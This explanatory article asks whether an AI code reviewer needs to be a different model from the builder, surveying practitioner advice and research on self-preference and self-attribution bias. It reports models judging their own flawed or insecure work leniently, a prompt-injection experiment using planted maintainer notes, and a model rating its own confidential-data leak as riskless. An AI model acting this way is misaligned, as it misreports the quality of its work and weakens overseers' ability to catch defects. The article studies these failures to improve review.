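# Must an AI reviewer be a different model from the builder, or only have a different role?

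## What can differ between a builder and its reviewer?

In AI code review, a language model checks a proposed change to a program before the change goes into service. The practice has spread along with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are language models fitted with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, a coding agent can read files, run commands and edit code by itself, as Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code explains. The *builder* is the model that, in a given session, produces the work under review, and the *reviewer* is the model that, in a given session, judges or corrects it. One model can do both jobs, though practitioners disagree about whether it should.

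*Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the example of a web service used by several customer organisations, or tenants. The service stores recent answers in a cache for reuse, each under a key. If the key contains only a user number, user 7 at one company can receive data that belongs to user 7 at another. A programmer tells an AI agent that entries are leaking between tenants and asks for a new key. The agent edits the file, adds a test, runs all the tests, and reports that they pass and that the fix is correct.

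Someone now has to decide whether the leak is fixed. The passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent wrote both the fix and the new test. A test that involves only one tenant would pass even if the leak were still there.

### Five things that can change

The most obvious difference is the **model**. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training, such as the Claude models or the GPT models. Same-model review uses the same model as builder and reviewer, while cross-family review uses a reviewer from a different family. Between these two, the reviewer can be a larger or newer model from the builder's own family. Many tools also have a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers, so a builder and reviewer that use the same model can still do very different amounts of reasoning.

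The **session** can also differ. A model can draw on its past work only through its context window, the text it is given when it produces its next words. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the window holds the entire conversation, including every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. One debugging session can fill tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and performance drops as the window fills. If the programmer asks the agent in the cache case to check its own fix in the same session, the agent rereads the bug report along with its own diagnosis, its abandoned attempts and its announcement that the fix is correct. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, from the same course, observes that in this position "agreement is the easy continuation". A fresh session is a new conversation in which the reviewer sees none of this, though it may still see standing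 project instructions, which Claude Code reads from a file at the start of every conversation.

A fresh session does not determine what **information** the reviewer gets. The programmer could paste the builder's whole transcript into it and undo most of the separation. UT Austin's list of common misunderstandings includes the idea that sharing the builder's diagnosis helps the reviewer. At the other extreme, the reviewer gets only the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes, which can be too little. If a second file outside the diff still builds the old cache key, the diff looks fine but the leak remains.

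A reviewer's **instructions** matter more than the word "reviewer" suggests. The prompt in OpenAI's programming guide *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* tells the model that "another engineer" made the change, asks only for problems that the change introduced, and asks for a verdict of correct or incorrect with a confidence score. The internet company Cloudflare runs several specialised reviewers on its own code, and its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) says most of the value comes from telling each one what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, is told to leave out theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

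Finally, a builder and its reviewer can differ in their **permissions**. A reviewer can be given separate permissions to read the files, run the program, edit the code or block the change. In static review, the reviewer only reads. OpenAI's recipe puts the reviewer in a read-only sandbox, and UT Austin lets only the builder write. Cloudflare's system can block a change, though a human can override it by typing "break glass". The managed service in Anthropic's *Code Review* posts comments that neither approve nor block the change.

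These settings can be changed independently. In Claude Code, each subagent (a helper session that the main agent starts and that reports back to it) has one field for its model and another for its tools. Role separation means giving the reviewer its own session, instructions and permissions, whichever model it uses. A team that switches from asking Claude to check its own work to having Codex review only the diff has both changed the model and separated the role, so any improvement could come from either change.

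### How to score a reviewer

Suppose 100 changes arrive and 20 of them are defective. An invented reviewer sorts them like this:

| | Reviewer flags a defect | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The five defective changes that the reviewer passed are false acceptances, and the ten sound changes it flagged are false rejections. Recall is the share of defective changes that the reviewer caught, 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, 15 of 25, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is about 67% here, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

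Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's value. This reviewer judges 85 of 100 changes correctly, only five more than a reviewer that accepts everything, which is useless because it lets all 20 defects through (zero recall). A better measure is the share of accepted changes that are sound. Before review, 80% of the changes were sound, and of the 75 that the reviewer accepted, 93% are. That difference of 13 percentage points is the verifier gain.

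The denominator also matters, because "false acceptance rate" could mean 5 of the 20 defective changes (25%) or 5 of the 75 accepted ones (about 7%). And when results are counted by change, a reviewer gets credit for flagging a bad change for the wrong reason, such as the cache's file format when the real fault is the key. Many evaluations avoid this by counting individual findings, but nobody has a full list of the defects in real code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's account of its own reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one of their tests contained only problems people had already identified, so it could not score a new finding without more human work.

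How much precision to trade for recall depends on the consequences of mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues value a finding at the probability that it is correct times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. At 60% precision, the average finding is worth 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes. OpenAI's team chose to give up some recall for precision, reasoning that people bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

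### Four answers

The reviewer can come from a different model family than the builder. Daniel Vaughan, who writes about Codex, argues in *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* (2026) that the same model should never be both builder and critic. A model that reasoned its way into a shortcut while building will, in Vaughan's view, do so again while reviewing, and better prompting cannot fix this. Vaughan says Claude can be the better reviewer of Codex's work without being the better model, because it was trained on different data and has different biases. The rule exempts renamed variables, formatting and documentation, but not authentication or changes to a database's structure.

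Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, reached a looser version through practice. In *Python Was Built for Humans. AI Just Changed Everything* (2026), he wants the review done in at least a different session and ideally by a different agent, because Claude seems less likely to find bugs that it made itself. OpenAI has made it easy to use a different agent by releasing an official plugin that runs Codex reviews inside Claude Code, its competitor's tool (Vaughan, 2026, *codex-plugin-cc*).

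This answer rests on two separate ideas. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Correlated errors occur when two models fail on the same items more often than their separate failure rates would predict. A model could judge its own code impartially and still miss the leak for the same reason it introduced the leak.

**The role can differ while the model stays the same.** Anthropic's guidance mostly takes this approach. It recommends a reviewer subagent that sees the diff and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change, and Anthropic expects this to help because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* likewise tells users to ask for a subagent that has not seen the discussion when they want an unbiased analysis. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues describe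 Codex's code generator and code reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks", although OpenAI trained that model specifically for review.

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, argues for separating the evaluator from the builder because agents tend to praise their own work. A separate evaluator is still a language model and tends to be lenient towards language models' output, but making it sceptical proved much easier than making a builder critical of itself. It still took several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt, because early versions would find a real problem and then dismiss it. This result almost directly contradicts Vaughan's claim about prompting, at least for leniency, but it doesn't address defects that a model cannot detect however strict its instructions.

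**One approach is to use the strongest reviewer available.** In Cloudflare's system, up to seven specialised reviewers report to a coordinator, which removes duplicates, discards false alarms and makes the final decision. Cloudflare reserves its most capable models for the coordinator and assigns cheaper ones to the other reviewers based on task difficulty. Its top tier contained both a Claude and a GPT model, so the system ranks models by ability, regardless of which family wrote the code. OpenAI's recipe recommends GPT-5.5, a top model of its time, for the "strongest code review accuracy". UT Austin also advises using a strong model and high effort for challenges to a program's architecture, and the cheapest reliable model for formatting.

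**Outside checks should carry more weight than any model's opinion.** An outside check is a test, an execution result or a human observation that does not depend on a model's judgment of the work. Anthropic tells users to give Claude a check it can run that ends in a pass or a fail, because otherwise Claude stops when the work looks done. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) argues that "eyeballing every line of code" was never the most effective way to validate a change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) proposes replacing the question of whether a human read the code with two others: what could go wrong with this change, and which check, automated or human, should catch it? Osmani (2026) insists in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship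 it.

In the cache case, an outside check can settle the disagreement. The reviewer in UT Austin's example complains that no test covers two tenants with the same user number. The builder points to a test that creates user 7 under tenants A and B and expects separate entries. That test fails with the old key, so it detects the leak, and the reviewer can confirm this without trusting anyone's judgement. The check still depended on someone thinking of the test, in this case the builder.

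Most real arrangements combine these differences. The Claude Code team first runs tests and the build, then a review in a fresh session, then more agents that look for bugs and vote on one another's findings. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) thinks this is a good process and objects only that every model in it is Claude.

### Difference or ability?

The evidence for choosing between these answers is hard to interpret because swapping the reviewer's model nearly always changes how good the reviewer is as well as which family it belongs to. *When the Codex review catches blocking issues the Claude review missed* (2026), a short post from the software-testing company mabl, illustrates this problem. Claude reviews every change at mabl, and anyone can request an additional Codex review, which regularly finds serious problems that Claude passed. Codex may be the better reviewer, or the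 benefit may come from having a second perspective, in which case Claude might find problems that Codex passed if their roles were reversed.

Factors other than model and role may also explain why a second review finds problems. A second look might help whoever takes it, since one review prompt, run five times, can return five different findings, as McKinney (2026) remarks in *AI Agents, The Mythical Agent Month, and My Wild AI Coding Setup*. People may also request the extra review mainly for changes that already worry them. Reviewers can also differ in effort. McKinney uses Codex to review Claude's work and rates Codex the best reviewer of three agents and Claude the worst. The explanation given is that Codex and Gemini reason for 60 to 90 seconds on average before judging, and Claude for about 15. If that is right, a Claude model that reasoned for longer might close much of the gap without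 a change of model family.

A fairer comparison has models A and B each build, then each review both sets of work, with the same session rules, information, instructions, permissions and effort. In an invented example, reviewer A catches 50% of the defects in A's code and reviewer B catches 70%, so cross-family review looks 20 points better. In B's code, reviewer B catches 65% and reviewer A catches 55%, so cross-family review looks 10 points worse. If the effects of reviewer ability and of coming from a different family simply add up, the benefit of a different family is the average of +20 and −10, which is 5 points. The other 15 of the 20 points come from B being the better reviewer, whichever model wrote the code.

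A team that tested only B on A's code would have attributed the whole 20-point gain to the reviewer being a different model. It would then have expected a similar gain from having A review B's code, but would have ended up with a worse reviewer. When a team adds a new reviewer and keeps the old one, as at mabl, the comparison also needs a control in which the first model reviews the same change again in another fresh session.

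## Do models favour their own work and that of their family?

Research on self-preference began with automatic grading. Developers who compare language models have thousands of answers to grade. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called a judge. The judge usually picks the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise comparison), but it can also score answers one at a time.

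For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models summarise news articles and then judge the summaries, including their own. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and those that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. The obvious explanation was that a model favours its own writing because it recognises it.

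Later that year, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri offered another explanation, that judges may favour text that is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a text has low perplexity for a model that gives its words high probabilities. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for it, because it chose likely words when writing. A judge that favours such text would therefore favour its own output even without recognising it.

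If models prefer their own text because they recognise it, another model from the same family should judge that text more fairly, since it didn't write it. If they prefer it because it is predictable to them, the other model may be little better, because similar text is predictable to models that share training data.

### How much of the preference is deserved?

If a model writes the better answer to 80 of 100 questions, a fair judge would pick that model's answers 80 times. When the judge is the same model, this looks like strong self-preference, even though every pick was correct. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a judge that scores every model's answers higher than humans do will also score its own higher.

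One solution is to use questions with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (the MMLU test) and short Python programming tasks (MBPP+), where running the code shows whether it works. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals. Every comparison ran in both orders, since judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

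The key cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is right. If a judge picks its own answer in such a case, the self-preference is legitimate when that answer is right and harmful when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer among the judges, was correct in 97% of the maths cases where it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

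These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. In 100 such cases, the judge's own answer might be right in 85 and wrong in 15. If the judge picks its own answer in 84 of the 85 and 12 of the 15, that answer is right in 88% of the 96 cases where the judge picks it, yet the judge also picks it in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. The second rate matters more for a reviewer, whose job is to catch the builder's mistakes. On the Python tasks, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that large judges preferred their own failing program to a working one in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

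Most questions have no such answer key. *Beyond the Surface*, by an unrelated team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead uses "gold judgments", the combined votes of three models from other families. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold panel picks the judge's answer. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while the gold panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would suggest mild favouritism, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs. The gold panel is an imperfect standard, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled comparisons.

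DBG scores fell steeply with size, from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. This is compatible with Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models back their own mistakes more often, because the DBG score averages over all answers and stronger models make fewer mistakes.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, went back to people. Three trained annotators scored each of 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models then scored the answers too. A regression split each model's score into parts:

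judge's score = judge's general leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus + adjustment for the quality being scored + noise

The own-work bonus measures self-preference. The family bonus applies only to answers from other models in the judge's family, so the two don't overlap. In the paper's made-up example, sensitivity is 0.8 and the own-work bonus is 0.25. If humans score two answers 0.5 each, the judge scores an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

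The real bonuses were far smaller, around 0.02 on a scale where average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.00, but that is still about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both of those models favoured their own answers, but older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on its summaries' faithfulness to the source. Claude and GPT judges also gave a bonus to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. One weakness, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, is that a bonus will include any real difference in quality that the judge detects and the annotators miss.

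### Favouritism or confusion?

All these methods try to correct for the quality of the answers, but none fully deals with a judge that cannot tell which answer is better. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If that answer deserves to win only 8% of the time, the judge gets a DBG score of 42 points without favouring either answer. This could account for most of the smallest Qwen model's very high score. The rate of harmful self-preference has the same problem because it covers only questions the judge got wrong, which are the ones it is least equipped to judge.

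Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, added the missing control. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the correct one. Then swap in a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that the judge votes for that. The difference is the part that self-preference can explain:

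excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

The question is equally hard for the judge both times. If the judge backs its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 47% of the time, self-preference can explain only the 3-point difference. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, the control uses answers that a panel of other models rated as worse.

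The team reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. The studies included both Chen teams' experiments and the news summary experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 had given its own inferior summaries a 47% to 49% chance of winning, but it gave other models' inferior summaries a chance 18 to 23 percentage points higher.

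The average makes the effect look more uniformly small than it is, because a judge whose preference turns negative counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets judges that keep much of theirs. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 62%, and 19 points of that remained after the control. Seven of the eleven judges kept a significant preference on MMLU, but only two did on the maths problems.

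Seven of the eleven judges also kept a preference on the Python tasks, the part closest to code review. Their remaining preferences ranged from 1 point for Llama 3.1 8B to 10 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-3B started with the largest preference of any judge, 50 points, and ended near zero, so a larger raw preference did not always mean a larger real one. Each judge's figure is rough because it is based on only 45 to 147 failed programs.

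The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that this reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more.

The other model's answer might be more obviously wrong, so the team repeated the comparison using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer, and then only substitutes from models with similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave similar results with more noise. A more serious problem for the question of reviewers is that the matching rule requires only the same outcome, so substitutes can come from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours everything that sounds like Qwen, and the substitute answer comes from another Qwen model,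 the subtraction removes that preference along with the confusion. The control therefore isolates a judge's preference for its *own* answers but may hide a preference for its family's.

### Preference for relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference directly, without showing any judge its own output. It used four families of models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts.

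Their main contribution is to show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others can easily mislead, because some families write better answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, an apparent preference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, apparently no preference. But Qwen wrote the best answers overall and Yi the worst.

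The better comparison holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The family preference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Controlling for quality with blind human ratings barely changed the estimate.

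The same data offer some support for Wataoka's explanation. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in a regression, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, because shared training could both make a text more predictable to a judge and lead the judge to favour it.

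*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), however, reports only minor family preferences. It used Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges to compare pieces of writing feedback, some of which came from smaller models in the same families. This was a side result, but the task is unusually relevant because the judges were comparing reviews.

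Models can also be biased against their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality before judging. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday prompts, then kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer and, as a baseline, pairs of other models' answers. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the answers was swapped.

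Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no clear tendency. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −23 points.

Among the 20 judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did little better than chance even when one answer was clearly better, so their negative scores mean little. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better answer in 84% of those easy cases, so poor judgment probably doesn't explain its result. The study is limited because only three of its 100 prompts involved code, and because the "other" answers sometimes came from models in the judge's own family, which mixes self-preference with family preference.

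#### Preference leakage

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train a new model on text that an existing model wrote. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Dawei Li and colleagues showed that a judge can favour models trained on data it generated. A team that pairs a builder and a reviewer from different companies could therefore still get some of the bias it was trying to avoid, if one of the models learned from the other's output.

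Few developers publish all their training data, so it is hard to know how common this is. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) suspect that most models are related to some degree, through training on one another's outputs or on similar data.

Shared training data can even make a judge look fairer. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues trained two different types of model on the same dataset, and self-preference fell in both. A plausible reason is that the models' answers became more alike, which left less difference for either judge to favour. If so, a team looking for an independent reviewer can't rely on a low self-preference score alone, because the score can be low either when the judge is impartial or when the two models give nearly the same answers.

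### Tests on code

The study by Pombal and colleagues comes closest to code review. Each of its twelve judges saw one program and one unit test at a time (a unit test is a small check that runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one) and predicted whether the program would pass. The programs were solutions to 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, with 5,685 tests in total. Running the tests gave the true answers, so the study didn't need human ratings or a gold panel.

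The team looked at tests that a program really failed and counted how often the judge said it had passed, which is a false acceptance. Their measure is a ratio: the judge's rate of false acceptance on its own programs, divided by its average rate on programs from unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A second version puts the programs of the judge's relatives on top instead of its own. The results for eight of the judges were:

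| Judge | Ratio for its own programs | Ratio for its relatives' programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5's figure is startling but needs careful reading, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly and the ratio may therefore compare two low rates. GPT-5 also wrote some of the best programs, and when a strong programmer fails, the fault tends to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. If subtle faults fully explained the ratio, it should fall to about 1 within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in the two hardest groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed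 between 1.3 and 2.8. But the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, dropped to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither reliably different from 1.

This comes closest to answering Roytburg and colleagues, but it is a weaker control than theirs because it matches programs by general difficulty rather than by the particular question. Pombal and colleagues matched more closely on a set of medical conversations, using only criteria that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed. GPT-5's ratio against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only slightly, from 1.52 to 1.46. In this test, however, they used a majority vote of five models as a proxy for the truth.

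Another result from the same study suggests that GPT-5's twenty-fold ratio is partly due to difficulty after all. When five judges from five families voted on each test, the majority still wrongly passed GPT-5's programs about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake each time. GPT-5's ratio could also depend on a fairly small number of programs, because each puzzle supplied about 32 tests on average and a wrong program can fail many of them at once. The reported confidence interval of 17 to 25 is probably too narrow because it treats every test as a separate observation.

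The leniency could also arise without favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a puzzle when it writes the program, it may misread it the same way when it judges the program. Sorting puzzles by average difficulty cannot remove this effect, because a puzzle might be hard only for GPT-5. GPT-oss-120B's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit self-recognition. Its only relative in the study was GPT-5, and it was more lenient towards GPT-5's programs than towards its own.

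Pombal and colleagues also tested recognition and predictability on the nine judges with downloadable weights. Self-preference remained when they compared only the text most predictable to each judge, with an average ratio of 1.48. It was more closely associated with recognition. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to identify. That favours Panickssery's explanation over Wataoka's, the reverse of what the family study found on everyday prompts. But the causation could run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to say it wrote a program that it judges correct.

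### From judging answers to finding defects

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers, while a reviewer usually has one change and has to find what is wrong with it. On a test of instruction-following, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored one answer or checked it against one criterion at a time. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer next to it. The large percentages from pairwise studies are therefore poor estimates of self-preference in review.

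The experiments also make the work easier than it is in practice. A judge that receives a program and a test only has to work out whether the program passes the test. In the cache example, the reviewer would have to think of testing two tenants with the same user number. No study of self-preference measures whether a model is worse at thinking of such a test for its own code. The programs are also short and self-contained, whereas a real change may break a file that the reviewer never opens. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, which were the most accurate judges in the tests on code.

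Like a reviewer in a fresh session, though, the judges did not see the conversation in which the answer was written. The results therefore exclude self-attribution bias, which arises when the conversation presents the work as the model's own.

The size of the effect depends on the task, even for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harsh on its own answers to everyday prompts, roughly neutral on instruction-following and medical conversations, and lenient on its own code. A model's score from a general study of bias may therefore not hold for code review.

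The invented reviewer that passed 5 of 20 defective changes gives a rough idea of what the code results would mean in practice. If that was its record on code from unrelated families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 1.8 carried over, it would pass about 9 of 20 defective changes it had written itself. Roytburg and colleagues estimated a smaller effect for short Python programs. An excess of 1 to 10 percentage points would mean at most two more defects passed in 20, and four of their eleven judges showed no significant excess.

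On these figures, moving the review to a sibling model does little to reduce leniency. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio for Claude Sonnet's programs was 1.7, almost the same as Sonnet's 1.8 for its own. A reviewer from an unrelated family would avoid this leniency if neither model had learned from the other. It could still miss a defect because it is a weaker reviewer or makes the same mistake as the builder.

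## Is the same model in a fresh session enough?

The studies of self-preference gave each judge a finished answer without the conversation behind it, but programmers often ask for a review by typing "did you miss anything?" into the session where the agent has just finished. If the earlier conversation is what makes the review lenient, the programmer can open a new session and keep the same model.

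If a fresh session of the same model is enough, a team that already builds with the best model it can get does not have to accept a weaker reviewer or find a second supplier. The review also adds relatively few tokens, about 5,000 against 50,000 or more for a typical session that produces the work, according to Song (2026) in *Cross-Context Review*. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports a notable improvement from giving its review agent a clean context, but gives no figures.

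### Where the work appears in the conversation

A model can judge its own work in the same reply that contains it, in a later turn when the user asks a follow-up question, or in a new session where the user pastes the work into a message.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these three layouts with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to measure how much more leniently models judge work that the conversation presents as their own. In the main test, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests were then used to check the patches. The team chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, to get plenty of plausible but wrong patches.

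The team summarised the ratings with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and always rating the passing patch higher gives a score of 1.

Suppose a judge gives three passing patches 9, 8 and 8, and two failing patches 5 and 3. All six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. If the judge raises the 5 to an 8, two of the six pairs become ties, which count as half, and AUROC falls to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating would have left it at 1, so generosity lowers a judge's AUROC when it goes mainly to bad work, but not when it applies equally to all work.

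In a new session, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ignoring ties, the judge rated the failing patch higher in 1 pair out of 100 in the new session, 8 in the later turn, and 11 in the same reply. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones. These figures come from patches that GPT-5 wrote, so they are not an average over the ten models.

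The effect on security was larger. Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer's notes in the code, with instructions to write something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept the patches in which the model had obeyed and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

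**Telling a model that it wrote the work has little effect on its rating.** In new sessions, the average rating of the same insecure patches typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that named the judge as the author, named another model or named nobody. The leniency appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation.

Telling a model that it wrote something can affect its behavior in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. When the prompt described the argument as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models abandoned their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, although the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.5 points. Deciding whether to abandon an answer is different from rating a patch, but there is no obvious reason to tell a reviewer that it wrote the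 code.

**The bias also appears mostly when a model judges work it actually wrote.** When the team put another model's patch in the judge's side of the conversation, as though the judge had written it, most of the leniency disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both self-attributed layouts.

Either a fresh session or a different model can therefore remove this bias, so a team that already reviews in fresh sessions can't expect switching models to reduce it further. A team could overlook the bias because developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of patches that someone else wrote, and on those patches a follow-up question in the same session seems to work as well as a new session.

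Varying how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason had no consistent effect on the bias in judgments of harmful code, so more reasoning was no substitute for a new session. But we can learn little from the experiment about what a different model would add beyond a fresh session, because an AUROC of 0.99 leaves almost no errors for another reviewer to correct. The tasks were also much simpler than real coding sessions, in which an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone asks for a review.

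### Mistakes inside a model's own answer

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examines an earlier moment, when a model has made a mistake partway through an answer and can still correct it. The experiment puts the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

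The question and the error are identical in both versions. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but leaves it in its own reply must have the knowledge to correct it, and has failed to use that knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers with the error in the model's reply ÷ share with the error in the user's message)

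For example, a model might recover in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 28% when the error is in its own reply. The blind spot is then 1 − 28 ÷ 80, or 65%. The measured average across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. People who write example answers for a model to imitate seldom leave in a mistake and then correct it, so the training data contains few corrections. In the usual datasets, the median example contains no words such as "wait" and "however". In two large datasets that reasoning models generated, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

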